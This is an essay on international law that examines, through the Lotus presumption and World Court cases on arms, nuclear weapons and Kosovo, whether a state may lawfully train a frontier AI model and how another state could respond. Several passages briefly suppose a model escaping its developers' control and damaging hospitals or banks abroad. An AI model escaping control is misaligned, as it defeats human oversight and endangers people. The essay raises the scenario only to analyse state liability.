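The UN Security Council has ordered states to disarm, which seems to conflict with a principle that depends on each state's acceptance. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the Council adopted resolution 687. It required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq gave notice of its acceptance within days because the formal ceasefire depended on it.

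So Iraq accepted the limits, though only after losing a war and with little choice. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The Council then decided in resolution 1718 that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and its ballistic missile programme, but North Korea's ambassador immediately rejected the resolution and walked out.

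The order fits paragraph 269 only if North Korea accepted it in advance. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, and North Korea joined the United Nations in 1991. The Charter is a treaty, so the words "by treaty" can cover this agreement. But the acceptance is weak, because North Korea agreed to a procedure and had no say in the particular limit that resulted.

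The Court is unlikely to have meant, in paragraph 269, that a state must consent to each separate limit on its arms. On that reading, the Security Council could never disarm an unwilling state, however serious the threat. The Court had no occasion to define the Council's powers, because a reservation in the American acceptance of its jurisdiction prevented it from applying the UN Charter to the dispute. The Charter itself seems to require consent, with an exception. Under Article 26, the Council draws up plans for a general system of arms regulation and submits them to the members. Under Chapter VII, it can impose binding measures on a particular state once it has found a threat to the peace.

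The Council could use the same power against an AI programme. It would have to determine that a training run threatened international peace, but it would not have to find that State A had broken any rule. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so the United States and China could each block action against their own programmes. Individual states do not hold this power, so State B gains little from it unless it can persuade the Council to act.

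### Use, threats, transfers and accidents

Paragraph 269 concerns the arms a state has, and other rules govern how the state uses them. In one of several examples in the same judgment, the Court held that the United States broke the law by laying naval mines in Nicaraguan waters, though nobody had suggested that it was forbidden to own them. The Court found by fourteen votes to one that the failure to warn shipping about the mines was a further breach.

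The ban on threatening force also applies whatever the size of a state's arsenal. The Court did not treat American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's border as a breach of the ban on force, so a display of strength is not automatically unlawful. But a state could breach the ban if it used its arsenal to threaten an attack unless its demand was met.

A state can also break the law by giving away weapons that it was free to own. The Court found that the United States broke the law by arming the contras. It said that supplying arms to rebels in El Salvador, as the United States accused Nicaragua of doing, would not amount to an armed attack but might well breach the bans on the use of force and intervention. If State A gave an insurgent group an AI system for attacking State B's power grid, State A's freedom to build the system would not be a defense.

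A lawful build-up may also count against a state under a particular treaty. The 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua allowed each side to take measures necessary to protect its "essential security interests". When the Court applied this clause to the American trade embargo, it asked whether Nicaragua's policies had in fact become a threat to those interests, not whether they were illegal. It found no evidence of such a threat. State B might therefore be able to invoke a similar clause in a trade treaty against a lawful AI programme, if it could show a real threat and the clause covered the measure it wanted to take.

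The sentence also does not cover accidents. If an ammunition depot explodes and kills people across a border, the neighbouring state's claim depends on whether the owner took reasonable care to prevent the harm, not on whether the owner was allowed to have the ammunition. State A could face the same kind of claim if a model it was free to build escaped its developers' control and damaged hospitals or banks in State B.

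## How did the World Court treat both statements in the 1996 nuclear weapons opinion?

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, often called the World Court, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The Lotus presumption and the armaments statement both came before the judges in that case. The court's answer, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), is the closest precedent for frontier AI because the judges had to assess a technology that could destroy civilisation and that no general treaty banned.

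The 1996 opinion is advisory, meaning it gives legal advice to a UN body and binds no state. Twenty-eight states filed written statements on the General Assembly's question, and the judges voted thirteen to one to answer it. Judge Oda voted against because the question did not arise from a concrete dispute.

### An argument over the word "permitted"

As in the Lotus case, the wording of the question mattered, because the General Assembly asked whether international law "permitted" the threat or use of nuclear weapons, which seemed to require the nuclear powers to find a permission. Some states objected that this was incompatible with a legal order built on sovereignty and consent. They argued that they could threaten or use nuclear weapons unless a treaty or custom prohibited it, citing both the Lotus judgment and paragraph 269 of the Nicaragua judgment.

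Other states answered that Lotus did not fit such different circumstances and questioned whether it was still good law. They also argued that paragraph 269 concerned only the possession of arms, not their use. The Sri Lankan judge agreed in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*, where he noted that France had quoted the passage at the hearings and wrote that it "clearly relates to possession, not use".

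This reply does little to weaken State A's argument, because building a model is closer to possessing a weapon than to using one. The Court summarised no reply that disputed the statement about possession in paragraph 269.

In paragraph 22 the Court neither endorsed nor rejected the two earlier statements. The nuclear-weapon states at the hearings had accepted, or at least did not dispute, that international law restricted what they could do. They accepted this above all for humanitarian law, the rules on how states may fight. The United States, for example, said that the law of armed conflict governed nuclear weapons just as it governed conventional ones. Because no one disputed that these rules applied, the judges could ask what the rules forbade, and the burden of proof mattered little. The Court therefore called the argument over "permitted" and the burden of proof "without particular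 significance" for the case.

A court asked about State A's training run might not be able to avoid the issue this way. State A would probably not concede that any comparable body of law governs training a model in peacetime, so the judges might have to decide what follows when there is no rule.

### Weapons become illegal by prohibition

In paragraph 52 the Court found that neither treaties nor custom specifically authorise the use of nuclear weapons or any other weapon. But it also found no rule that makes a weapon's legality depend on such an authorisation. State practice showed that particular weapons had become illegal because states prohibited them, not because nobody had authorised them.

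The Court reached the result that the states relying on Lotus had wanted, but it did so by looking at how states had dealt with weapons in the past. It did not cite Lotus at this point or argue from sovereignty. This fits Wani's suggestion that the starting point can differ between fields. Paragraph 52 is therefore good authority on weapons but weak on anything else, so its value to State A depends on whether frontier AI counts as an armament.

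The General Assembly had asked only about the threat or use of nuclear weapons. But a state that needs no specific authorisation to use a weapon can hardly need one to own it. Paragraph 52 therefore supports the armaments statement by inference, although the Court did not draw the connection.

The Court then looked for a prohibition. Some states argued that nuclear weapons fell under old bans on poison and poison gas, including the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Court disagreed, because in practice states had applied those texts only to weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. In paragraph 57 it observed that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction through specific instruments, such as the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. The treaties on nuclear weapons restricted who could acquire them, where states could deploy them and how they could test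 them. The Court thought these treaties might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no "comprehensive and universal prohibition" in treaties or custom.

States have followed this pattern since. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in 2021, bans possession as well as use, but it binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

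The Court also found no prohibition in customary law. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and some governments took this as evidence of a prohibition. The nuclear powers replied that circumstances that might justify use had not arisen. The Court found states too "profoundly divided" on the point for it to infer *opinio juris*, much as its predecessor had refused in 1927 to infer a duty from the rarity of prosecutions. The General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained.

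The Chinese judge Shi Jiuyong objected to the weight the Court gave to nuclear deterrence. He said the policy had no legal significance for customary law, and pointed out that the states relying on it, though powerful, were a small minority of the more than 185 states in the international community. The same disagreement would arise over AI if most governments condemned a kind of training that a few leading states continued, and the majority's approach in 1996 would favour those few states.

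Some states also argued that the General Assembly would not have called for a convention against using nuclear weapons if their use had already been illegal. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) answered with the example of genocide. In 1946 the Assembly called for a convention on genocide in the same resolution that affirmed it was already a crime. By the same logic, a government that campaigns for an AI treaty is not conceding that existing law allows what the treaty would ban.

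### When possession becomes a threat

The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as force itself, and some states argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons was a threat. In paragraphs 47 and 48 the Court said that if using force would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. A state may not, for example, threaten force to obtain another state's territory or to make it follow a particular political or economic path. A state may declare that it is ready to defend itself, provided the defence would be lawful.

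Possession alone therefore does not break the ban. The Court accepted that possession may justify inferring that the owner is prepared to use the weapons, since deterrence works only if that intention is credible. But whether the owner breaks the ban depends on the use of force it has in mind. That use would be unlawful if it were directed against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or if, as an act of defence, it would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate. The Court did not say whether any nuclear power's actual policy passed this test.

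State B would thus need evidence of how State A intends to use its model. Possessing a general-purpose model is weaker evidence of intent to use force than possessing a warhead, because the model has many uses that involve no force.

The rule also restricts State B, which might make the kind of deterrent threat that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. If striking State A's datacentre would be an unlawful use of force, then threatening to strike it would also be unlawful, even if the threat worked and State B never had to carry it out.

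### Old rules and a new weapon

The Court found no specific ban, so it turned to general rules. Humanitarian law forbids states to attack civilians, to use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets, or to cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court also cited the Martens Clause of 1899, under which the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in cases that no treaty covers.

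States developed most of these rules before nuclear weapons existed, and the conferences that updated them in 1949 and the 1970s did not deal with nuclear weapons. The Court held in paragraph 86 that the rules nonetheless apply to nuclear weapons, as they do to all weapons, including future ones. It considered it significant that no state had claimed an exemption because nuclear weapons were new.

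The Court was more cautious about environmental law. It confirmed that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. But it did not think environmental treaties were meant to deprive a state of its right of self-defence. Instead, a state had to weigh environmental damage when judging whether an attack was necessary and proportionate.

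The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law because nobody can contain their effects in space or time. The United Kingdom had argued that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill few civilians. The Court replied that no state defending limited use had specified when such use would be justified or whether it would tend to escalate. But the judges also lacked a sufficient basis to conclude that every use would be illegal, so they found that use would "generally" violate the law of armed conflict.

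That finding passed by seven votes to seven, on the casting vote of President Mohammed Bedjaoui. The tie understates how many judges thought using nuclear weapons was unlawful, because they had to vote on the finding together with a second sentence about self-defence, which several disliked. Shahabuddeen and Weeramantry voted against the paragraph even though both thought use unlawful, and Weeramantry wanted the Court to write "always" instead of "generally". Counting these two, at least nine of the fourteen judges held that use was generally unlawful.

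### The question the Court could not answer

In the second sentence, the Court said it could not "conclude definitively" whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme case of self-defence, with its survival at stake. It pointed to every state's right to survive, the long practice of deterrence, and the reservations nuclear powers had attached to their promises not to use the weapons. It attributed its doubt to both the state of the law and the facts before it.

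A *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear") is a finding that the law is insufficient to answer a question. Under the Lotus presumption, states are free to act unless a prohibition can be shown, so a court that finds no prohibition should declare the act lawful. The World Court did not do so in its 1996 opinion.

Shahabuddeen argued that a *non liquet* was impossible here because the law gave an answer even if it was silent on nuclear weapons. States could use them if the usual reading of Lotus was right, but not if states needed an authorisation. The Court only had to decide which principle applied.

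The Russian judge Vladlen Vereshchetin defended the outcome. He reasoned that the General Assembly had asked the judges to state the law, so if they found a gap they should report it and leave states to fill it. Schwebel, by then the Court's vice-president, complained that on the supreme issue of the age the Court had discovered "that it has no opinion", according to the summary in the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). He believed events had shown that nuclear threats could be lawful in extraordinary circumstances. His example was the 1991 Gulf War, when what Iraq took to be a nuclear threat may have deterred it from using chemical and biological weapons.

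The Court's refusal to answer is limited evidence against treating the Lotus presumption as automatic. The judges knew that humanitarian law applied and doubted whether it left room for an exception when a state faced destruction. Doubt about how far a rule reaches does not imply any view on what happens when there is no rule, which is the situation State A would claim to be in. The Court came closer to that situation in its 2010 opinion on Kosovo.

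### Four judges on Lotus

All fourteen judges of the International Court of Justice attached individual texts to the opinion, and these contain sharply opposed readings of the 1927 judgment.

The French judge Gilbert Guillaume accepted Lotus most fully. He cited it alongside paragraph 269 as proof that international law comes from the consent of states, and he noted that treaties on particular weapons are written as prohibitions. A Tokyo court hearing a case about the atomic bombings had said in 1963 that a new weapon is legal as long as international law does not prohibit it. Guillaume concluded that if the law was silent on the extreme case, "States remain free to act as they intend", and the World Court had implicitly accepted that deterrence was lawful.

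Guillaume relied on Lotus, but he also thought that no legal system could deprive its subjects of the right to defend their existence. His Tokyo example is weak because, as Shahabuddeen pointed out, the Japanese judges found that international law prohibited the bombings, so they never had to decide what would follow if there were no prohibition.

President Bedjaoui drew the opposite conclusion from the same silence. In *Declaration of President Bedjaoui*, Bedjaoui (1996) predicted that some people would "resurrect" Lotus and insisted that it had "very limited application" here. He thought it belonged to a period with few international institutions, when the law did little more than help states to coexist. Since then, he wrote, states had developed a law of co-operation and recognised obligations to the international community as a whole. The judges in 1927 had permitted Turkey's conduct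 because they found no rule against it, whereas those in 1996 gave neither permission nor prohibition. He therefore understood the opinion to mean that an act is not authorised merely because the law does not expressly prohibit it.

Bedjaoui's casting vote carried the paragraph, but his reading of it was not the Court's, because he acknowledged that the judges who supported it each had their own interpretation. If he meant that a weapon needs authorisation, he contradicted paragraph 52. His declaration is better read as a warning that states may not treat a court's doubt as permission.

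In Shahabuddeen's reading, the 1927 judges took for granted that the world of "co-existing independent communities" they described would survive whichever way they decided a case about a collision. He thought a state's freedom could not include a right to destroy the system on which every state's freedom depends. He would therefore require an authorisation for acts that could annihilate humanity, and he found none for nuclear weapons. He compared allowing such acts without authorisation to a story in Herodotus, in which Persian judges found no law allowing a brother to marry his sister but did find one allowing the king to do as he pleased. He likewise warned against stretching paragraph 269, which concerned the possession of arms whose use nobody had challenged, to a subject the Court had not had in mind.

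State B would most want to use Shahabuddeen's argument, since some people who fear frontier AI think it could cause human extinction. He treated the risk of annihilation as sufficient, without requiring certainty. But he also asked whether the international community as a whole recognised that risk. For nuclear weapons, he could cite several treaties and a 1978 General Assembly document, adopted by consensus, that warned of humanity's "self-extinction". State B would need a comparable record for AI.

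Shahabuddeen was also writing about the use of nuclear weapons, whereas State B objects to the development of AI. This difference may matter less for AI than for warheads, because a stored warhead normally does nothing until someone launches it, while a model might escape or cause damage while developers are training or testing it. Even so, Shahabuddeen was dissenting, and the Court did not adopt his exception.

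Weeramantry rejected the presumption outright. He called a legal system in which everything not expressly prohibited is permitted "a primitive system indeed". He wrote that if someone invented a ray that incinerated every living thing within a hundred miles, it would be ridiculous to wait for a treaty before declaring its use in war illegal. He added that the Lotus Court was dealing with peacetime relations and could not have intended to override the humanitarian law that existed in 1927.

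Weeramantry's example of the ray is a good answer to anyone who insists that a weapon is illegal only if a treaty names it, but the Lotus Court did not require such a treaty. The example also shows only that using the ray in war would be illegal, not that building it would be.

### The duty to negotiate and the Marshall Islands cases

The judges found unanimously that there is an obligation to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and to bring them to a conclusion, a point the General Assembly had not raised. The Court based this obligation on Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which then had 182 parties, and read it as a duty to achieve disarmament and not merely to hold talks.

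The Court did not say in its operative sentence whether states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty also have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament. Judge Bedjaoui thought the duty had become customary law and applied to all states. Judge Guillaume feared that the Court had gone beyond the question it was asked. The duty does not make existing arsenals illegal in the meantime, though a state that refused to negotiate could be in breach of it.

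The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to enforce the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament by filing applications against all nine nuclear-armed states, but only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The cases against India and Pakistan depended on customary international law because neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

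In October 2016 the Court dismissed all three of the Marshall Islands' cases without reaching the merits, so it has never ruled on whether the duty binds states outside the treaty. It held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued, because the three governments could not have known that the country opposed their particular conduct. Its general statement at a conference in Mexico that nuclear-armed states were failing in their legal obligations was not enough. The British case was decided by the president's casting vote after an eight-to-eight tie, and the other two by nine votes to seven. State B should therefore send State A a specific legal complaint before going to court.

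### What each side could take from the opinion

State A could cite paragraph 52 to show that a state needs no licence to possess a weapon, and so needs no licence for an AI system that counts as a weapon. State B could reply with paragraph 86, under which rules can apply to a weapon they do not name.

But humanitarian law was relevant in 1996 because the Assembly had asked about using a weapon. To challenge a training run in peacetime, State B would have to find a general rule that applies while a technology is still being developed.

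## Does silence in the law amount to permission?

Suppose State B's lawyers search every treaty, custom and general principle and find nothing that forbids State A's training run. State A may then argue that the Lotus presumption makes the run lawful. This could mean that conduct is not unlawful if no rule forbids it, that State B has to prove the rule it accuses State A of breaking, or that State A has a right to train the model, which State B must respect. Lawyers often treat these claims as one and call it Lotus, but the first two could be true even if State A has no such right.

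### What follows from the absence of a rule

The claim about breach hardly depends on the Lotus judgment, because a state cannot breach an obligation it does not have. But the claim is only as reliable as the search for obligations, which has to cover general duties as well as treaties that mention AI.

The claim about proof matters when the evidence for a rule is mixed. If State B alleges a new customary rule against certain training runs but there is too little evidence of state practice and *opinio juris*, its case fails. International judges also look for the law themselves, as they did in *Lotus* in 1927, so State B does not have to prove the rule alone. Even if State B loses, a few more years of state practice could lead to the opposite result in a later case.

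The claim that State A has a right to pursue its AI programme goes further, because it puts a duty on State B to respect that programme. The Lotus presumption itself counts against this claim. If a court may not presume restrictions on the independence of states, it may not presume this duty, which would restrict State B's independence, so State A would have to find a rule that creates the duty.

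### Weak and strong permission

Philosophers call an act weakly permitted when no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted when a rule grants a right to do it. Early space law provides examples of both. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, no treaty dealt with satellites, and Moscow had not asked the countries beneath the orbit for consent. No government formally protested. The flight was at most weakly permitted, and states could still have agreed that their sovereignty extended as high as a satellite's orbit. Instead, they declared space free for exploration and use by all states in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which made launching a satellite strongly permitted.

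A weak permission lasts only until a rule against the act appears. A strong permission can survive a later restriction, or at least raise the question of which rule prevails. The armaments statement describes a weak permission, since it grants no right to arm. By contrast, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty refers to an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. State A would need a text like that to claim a strong permission for its training run.

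Governments have seldom claimed a strong permission to arm, even when it would have helped them. Neff (2015), in *The Dormancy, Rise and Decline of Fundamental Liberties of States*, looked for such claims in past disputes over broken treaties. In 1870 Russia renounced the treaty clauses that demilitarised the Black Sea, pleading a change of circumstances. In 1935 Germany renounced the arms limits in the Treaty of Versailles, arguing that the Allies had failed to disarm in return. Neither government argued that every state has a basic liberty to arm.

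Germany came closer in 1936, when it renounced the Locarno Treaty and sent troops into the Rhineland. It invoked a nation's "fundamental right" to secure its frontiers, but formally argued that France had broken the treaty first. Both countries had accepted limits by treaty, so they could not rely on the absence of a rule. An overriding right to arm would have been the obvious argument if they had expected other governments to accept it. Their choice of narrower arguments is modest evidence that no such right existed.

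### Two states and one supply of chips

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld drew a related distinction between claim-rights and liberties in the early twentieth century, and Neff applies it to states. A claim-right always corresponds to someone else's duty. If a treaty lets one state build a military base in another, the host has a duty to allow it. A liberty is only the absence of a duty. A person who is free to speak has no duty to stay silent, but nobody has a duty to listen.

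Suppose a factory in State C can make 100,000 advanced chips this year, and States A and B each want all of them for a frontier model. No rule forbids either purchase, so each state has a liberty to buy the whole supply, although only one of them can. If State B outbids State A, State A loses the chips but State B breaks no duty, because State A's liberty to buy them does not include a claim that State B leave them alone. State B could also persuade State C to stop selling to State A, unless a trade agreement or another rule forbade it.

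Suppose State B sends saboteurs to wreck State A's datacentre. State A can object because other states have duties not to use force against it or intervene in its affairs. These duties protect the datacentre because it is on State A's territory, just as they would protect a furniture warehouse there. They do not depend on a right to train AI models, and they would not automatically disappear if the training were unlawful.

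Thomas Hobbes described what happens when states have liberties and no such duties. In the state of nature, he wrote, "one by right invades, the other by right resists". Modern law has taken away the liberty to invade. If it contains no rule against State A's training run, State A remains free to train, but State B is no longer free to stop it by force. This can look much like a right to train, which may be why people easily mistake a weak permission for a strong one.

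The difference still affects what State B may do. If State A has only a liberty, State B can hinder the programme by any means that no rule forbids, such as hiring away its engineers or campaigning for a treaty against it. If State A had a claim-right to develop the model without interference, State B would have to justify some of those actions.

States can also lose a liberty of this kind. Neff argues that a state's domestic affairs are whatever international law does not regulate at the time. Governments were once free to decide how to run criminal trials and whether to punish their critics, but human rights law now limits both. States could likewise bring AI training under international rules.

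### The Kosovo opinion

On 17 February 2008, 109 of the 120 members of Kosovo's assembly declared independence from Serbia. At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether the declaration was "in accordance with international law". The ICJ's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010) distinguishes weak from strong permission more clearly than either Lotus or Nicaragua.

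In paragraph 56 the Court held that the answer depended on whether international law prohibited the declaration. The General Assembly had not asked about a right, and the Court contrasted its request with a question the Supreme Court of Canada faced in 1998, which was whether international law gave Quebec's government a right to secede. The Court added that an act may avoid violating international law "without necessarily constituting the exercise of a right conferred by it".

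The Court therefore looked only for a prohibition. It found that many groups had declared independence since the eighteenth century, often against fierce opposition from the parent state, and that state practice as a whole did not treat declaring independence as illegal. Some governments argued that the principle of territorial integrity implied a ban. The Court replied that this principle applies only between states. Others cited Security Council resolutions condemning declarations in Southern Rhodesia, northern Cyprus and the Bosnian Serb republic. The Court attributed the illegality in those cases to a connection with unlawful force or other grave violations, not to the declarations themselves.

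The court found that neither general international law nor the special rules the Security Council had made for Kosovo in 1999 prohibited the declaration of independence. It therefore concluded, by ten votes to four, that the declaration had not violated international law. It did not decide whether Kosovo's people had a right to separate from Serbia, a subject on which the participating states held "radically different views".

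*Kosovo Advisory Opinion* (2011), a comment in *The American Journal of International Law*, treats it as puzzling that the majority neither invalidated nor endorsed the declaration. This is less puzzling if the Court found a weak permission and left open whether there was a strong one.

State A could use the Court's method if the General Assembly asked whether a training run was in accordance with international law. The judges would probably look for a prohibition and would not require State A to show a right. But under paragraph 56, State A could not present a favourable answer as proof that it had a right to carry out the run. The Kosovo judges could draw on more than two centuries of experience with declarations of independence, whereas states have had only a few years to react to frontier AI. The absence of a rule is better evidence that states accept an activity when they have had many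 occasions to object to it.

The people who declared Kosovo's independence were not acting for a recognised state, but the Court still asked whether a rule prohibited what they did, as it would have asked about a state. The claim that an act breaches the law only if a rule prohibits it therefore seems not to depend on sovereignty. It follows from what it means to violate the law, so it gives a sovereign state no special entitlement.

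### Judge Simma's objection

Judge Bruno Simma agreed with the result but wrote in *Declaration of Judge Simma* that the Court's approach reflected "an old, tired view of international law".

The first was that the Court read the question too narrowly. "In accordance with" is a broad phrase, and the General Assembly could have asked only about prohibitions. Simma thought the Court should also have examined permissive rules, including whether self-determination allows a people to secede, perhaps as a remedy for severe mistreatment. Many participants had argued the point, and the declaration itself appealed to the will of Kosovo's people. Under the Court's approach, even a clearly recognised right to declare independence would not have changed the answer.

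Simma also objected to the presumption, accusing the Court of moving straight from the lack of a prohibition to permissibility, so that everything not expressly prohibited carries "the same colour of legality". He thought this ignored degrees of non-prohibition, "ranging from 'tolerated' to 'permissible' to 'desirable'". An act that international law merely tolerates, he wrote, is "not illegal" but not necessarily "legal".

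Simma also wanted the Court to consider whether international law can be deliberately neutral or silent. Such silence would not be a *non liquet*, because it is clear that states have not regulated the subject and may never do so. He did not think that admitting this would threaten the coherence of international law.

His criticism is partly unfair, because in paragraph 56 the Court expressly refused to treat the lack of a prohibition as a right. Peters makes a more moderate version of the criticism in *Does Kosovo Lie in the Lotus-Land of Freedom?* (2011), finding that the Court reached the right result by a method that was not fully satisfactory, partly because it equated the absence of a prohibition with conformity with the law.

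Simma also did not explain what legal consequences would follow from each degree. If State B wants to take countermeasures, it makes no difference whether State A's training run is tolerated or desirable, because neither is a breach. But a court might read an ambiguous treaty more generously towards an activity that states had encouraged than towards one they had only tolerated, and governments negotiating new rules might find the tolerated activity easier to restrict.

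The idea of deliberate silence is hard to apply to a technology that nobody foresaw. States' silence would suggest toleration if they had discussed a ban on certain training runs and decided against it, but it would be no evidence of what they accept if they had never considered the question. The longer governments negotiate over frontier AI without forbidding its development, the harder it becomes for State B to call the lack of a rule an oversight.

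### Lotus in the Arrest Warrant case

In April 2000 a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, accusing him of war crimes and crimes against humanity in his own country. Yerodia was neither Belgian nor in Belgium. The Congo sued, and the ICJ held in February 2002 that the warrant violated the minister's immunity. The court did not decide whether Belgium had jurisdiction over the alleged crimes.

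In a joint separate opinion, Judges Rosalyn Higgins, Pieter Kooijmans and Thomas Buergenthal did discuss jurisdiction (ICJ, 2002). Belgium had relied on Lotus to argue that it could prosecute such crimes wherever they occurred. The three judges warned that applying the 1927 dictum in some fields would have "clear attendant dangers", and referred to Shahabuddeen's dissent on nuclear weapons. They called the dictum "the high water mark of laissez-faire in international relations" and said other tendencies had significantly overtaken its era.

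They explained the change by pointing to treaties against hijacking, hostage-taking and torture, in which states had agreed that offenders should not escape punishment. A state that claims universal jurisdiction over atrocities says it is acting for the international community, whereas the Lotus judges described a world of separate, equal states.

Although the three judges distrusted Lotus as a general theory of state freedom, they did not discard the presumption completely. They thought it still had potential for jurisdiction over international crimes, and their reasoning resembled that of the 1927 judgment. They found virtually no examples of states exercising universal jurisdiction in its pure form, but they did not infer from this that it was unlawful. They wrote that states do not have to legislate up to the limit of what international law allows, and that the national cases contained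 no *opinio juris* that such jurisdiction was illegal. They then looked for positive signs that states accepted it.

In her dissent (ICJ, 2002), Christine Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium appointed for the case, argued under separate headings that international law does not prohibit universal jurisdiction over these crimes and that it permits it. State A's lawyers would do well to argue both points separately too, because showing that no rule forbids a training run does not settle whether State A has a right to conduct it.

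### Keeping the presumption and dropping consent

Scholars still disagree about whether Lotus is good law, partly because they mean different things by "Lotus". Vöhringer's *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law* (2021) separates the presumption from the consent theory on which the 1927 judges based it. Vöhringer considers that theory outdated, because custom can bind a state that never agreed to it, and no state can opt out of a peremptory norm such as the ban on torture.

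The presumption can survive without the theory because it does not determine where prohibitions come from. If a state tortures prisoners and has never accepted any rule against torture, a court can begin by presuming that the torture is lawful, then find the peremptory norm and hold that the state has violated it. Vöhringer thinks the same procedure would work for obligations from the Security Council or even from natural law.

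Vöhringer finds this procedure in ICJ decisions that do not expressly rely on Lotus. In the Fisheries case of 1951, the Court asked whether any rule prevented Norway from drawing its coastal baselines as it had, and concluded that Norway's method was not contrary to international law. That year it also held that Colombia did not have to hand over a Peruvian politician sheltering in its embassy in Lima. The relevant convention did not settle the matter, and the Court refused to infer an obligation from this gap.

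Vöhringer also argues on practical grounds that states need to be free to act in new circumstances, even if later rules restrict them. If they needed authorisation for everything they did, they could not respond to an unexpected pandemic until a rule allowing it had formed, and international institutions are usually too weak to respond in their place.

For an unforeseen AI technology, this view would let State A begin training without permission. But if State B could show that a rule bound every state, it could rely on that rule even if State A had never accepted it, and State A could not argue that it is free until it consents to a limit. Vöhringer counts the armaments statement as an endorsement of the presumption, but the example is awkward because the statement refers to rules "accepted by the State concerned", which sounds much like the consent theory that Vöhringer rejects.

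The pandemic argument is also weaker when applied to AI. A government that closes its borders during an outbreak is responding to a danger, whereas State A's training run may be the source of one. The need to act quickly in a crisis would support State B's freedom to protect itself at least as much as State A's freedom to build.

Another difficulty is that the modernised presumption decides very little. Vöhringer argues that requiring authorisation is logically the same as banning unauthorised conduct. An international rule requiring a licence for every large training run would therefore be compatible with Lotus. The logic is sound, but it means the presumption matters only when no rule applies at all, and Vöhringer accepts that such cases are becoming less common.

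### Was the judgment misread?

Others defend the judgment by arguing that it never contained the broad principle. Pellet (2017), a former chairman of the International Law Commission, makes this case in *Lotus, quantos despropósitos são proferidos em teu nome!* ("Lotus, how much nonsense is uttered in your name!"), a translation of a 2008 French essay. He accepts that nobody should presume limits on independence. But the Court referred to usages that states *generally* accept, which is less than unanimity, and it wrote in the same passage that international law imposes limits on states. Serdy likewise finds that many critics of Lotus attack propositions that the majority never endorsed.

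Pellet argues that even if everything not prohibited is permitted, this holds only for what a state does within its own territory. For acts of state power in another country, the Court put the opposite rule first, that they are prohibited unless specifically permitted. Sovereignty also has built-in limits, because every state has it equally and each state's freedom must be compatible with that of the others. In 1931 Max Huber, whose casting vote had decided the Lotus case, defended the judgment in similar terms, denying that it allowed each state to ignore situations created by another. He wrote that where the liberties of states really conflict, the law has to supply a solution.

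If Huber's remark describes the judgment correctly, State A cannot settle the matter by showing that no rule mentions its training run. The contest over chips probably needs no special solution, because the law can leave it to the market. But if State A's model might escape and damage State B's hospitals, State A's freedom to take risks conflicts with State B's freedom to run its own affairs, and a court following Huber would have to decide which prevails.

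The territorial reading helps State A because the datacentre is in its territory. It helps less if developers connect the model to foreign networks during training, because part of the activity then takes place abroad.

Huber's remark has its own weakness because he does not say what the solution should be. The idea that equal states must coexist could support a ban on dangerous training, a duty to consult neighbouring states, or a duty to pay for any damage with no limit on the training itself. A court would have to find the answer in some other rule. Huber also wrote four years after the judgment, and his explanation does not show that the five other judges in the majority shared his view.

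### Filling the gap with principles

Some lawyers argue that when no specific rule exists, courts should reason from general principles or the interests of the international community, and never let a state benefit from the gap. The argument is strongest for new technology, because if states have never considered a danger, their silence does not show that they agreed to accept it. Presuming that states are free to act then favours whichever state builds first, and the damage may be irreversible before the others can negotiate a treaty.

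International judges have sometimes reasoned this way. Treaties contained far fewer rules for civil wars than for wars between states, but in 1995 the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held that weapons banned in international wars were banned in civil wars too. Vöhringer notes that the tribunal cited some state practice but relied mainly on "elementary considerations of humanity and common sense".

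A trade-law blog post, *The "Old Tired" Lotus Principle in the Kosovo Case*, gives an example from the World Trade Organization (WTO). When American officials calculated whether an exporter was selling too cheaply in the United States, they counted sales above the normal price as zero instead of letting them offset the cheaper ones. This practice, called zeroing, raised import duties. The WTO's anti-dumping agreement did not expressly ban it, so on Lotus reasoning the United States could continue. But the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the practice, relying on principles it drew from the agreement's text.

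Even the Fisheries case gives this camp some support. The Court found no technical rule as precise as the one Britain alleged, but, as Pellet points out, it still tested Norway's baselines against broader principles. A court could likewise find that no rule caps the size of a training run and still ask whether State A had taken any account of its neighbours. Peters makes a comparable argument about secession, which she says should have to meet procedural requirements to be lawful. Such conditions would restrict how State A trained its model without forbidding the training.

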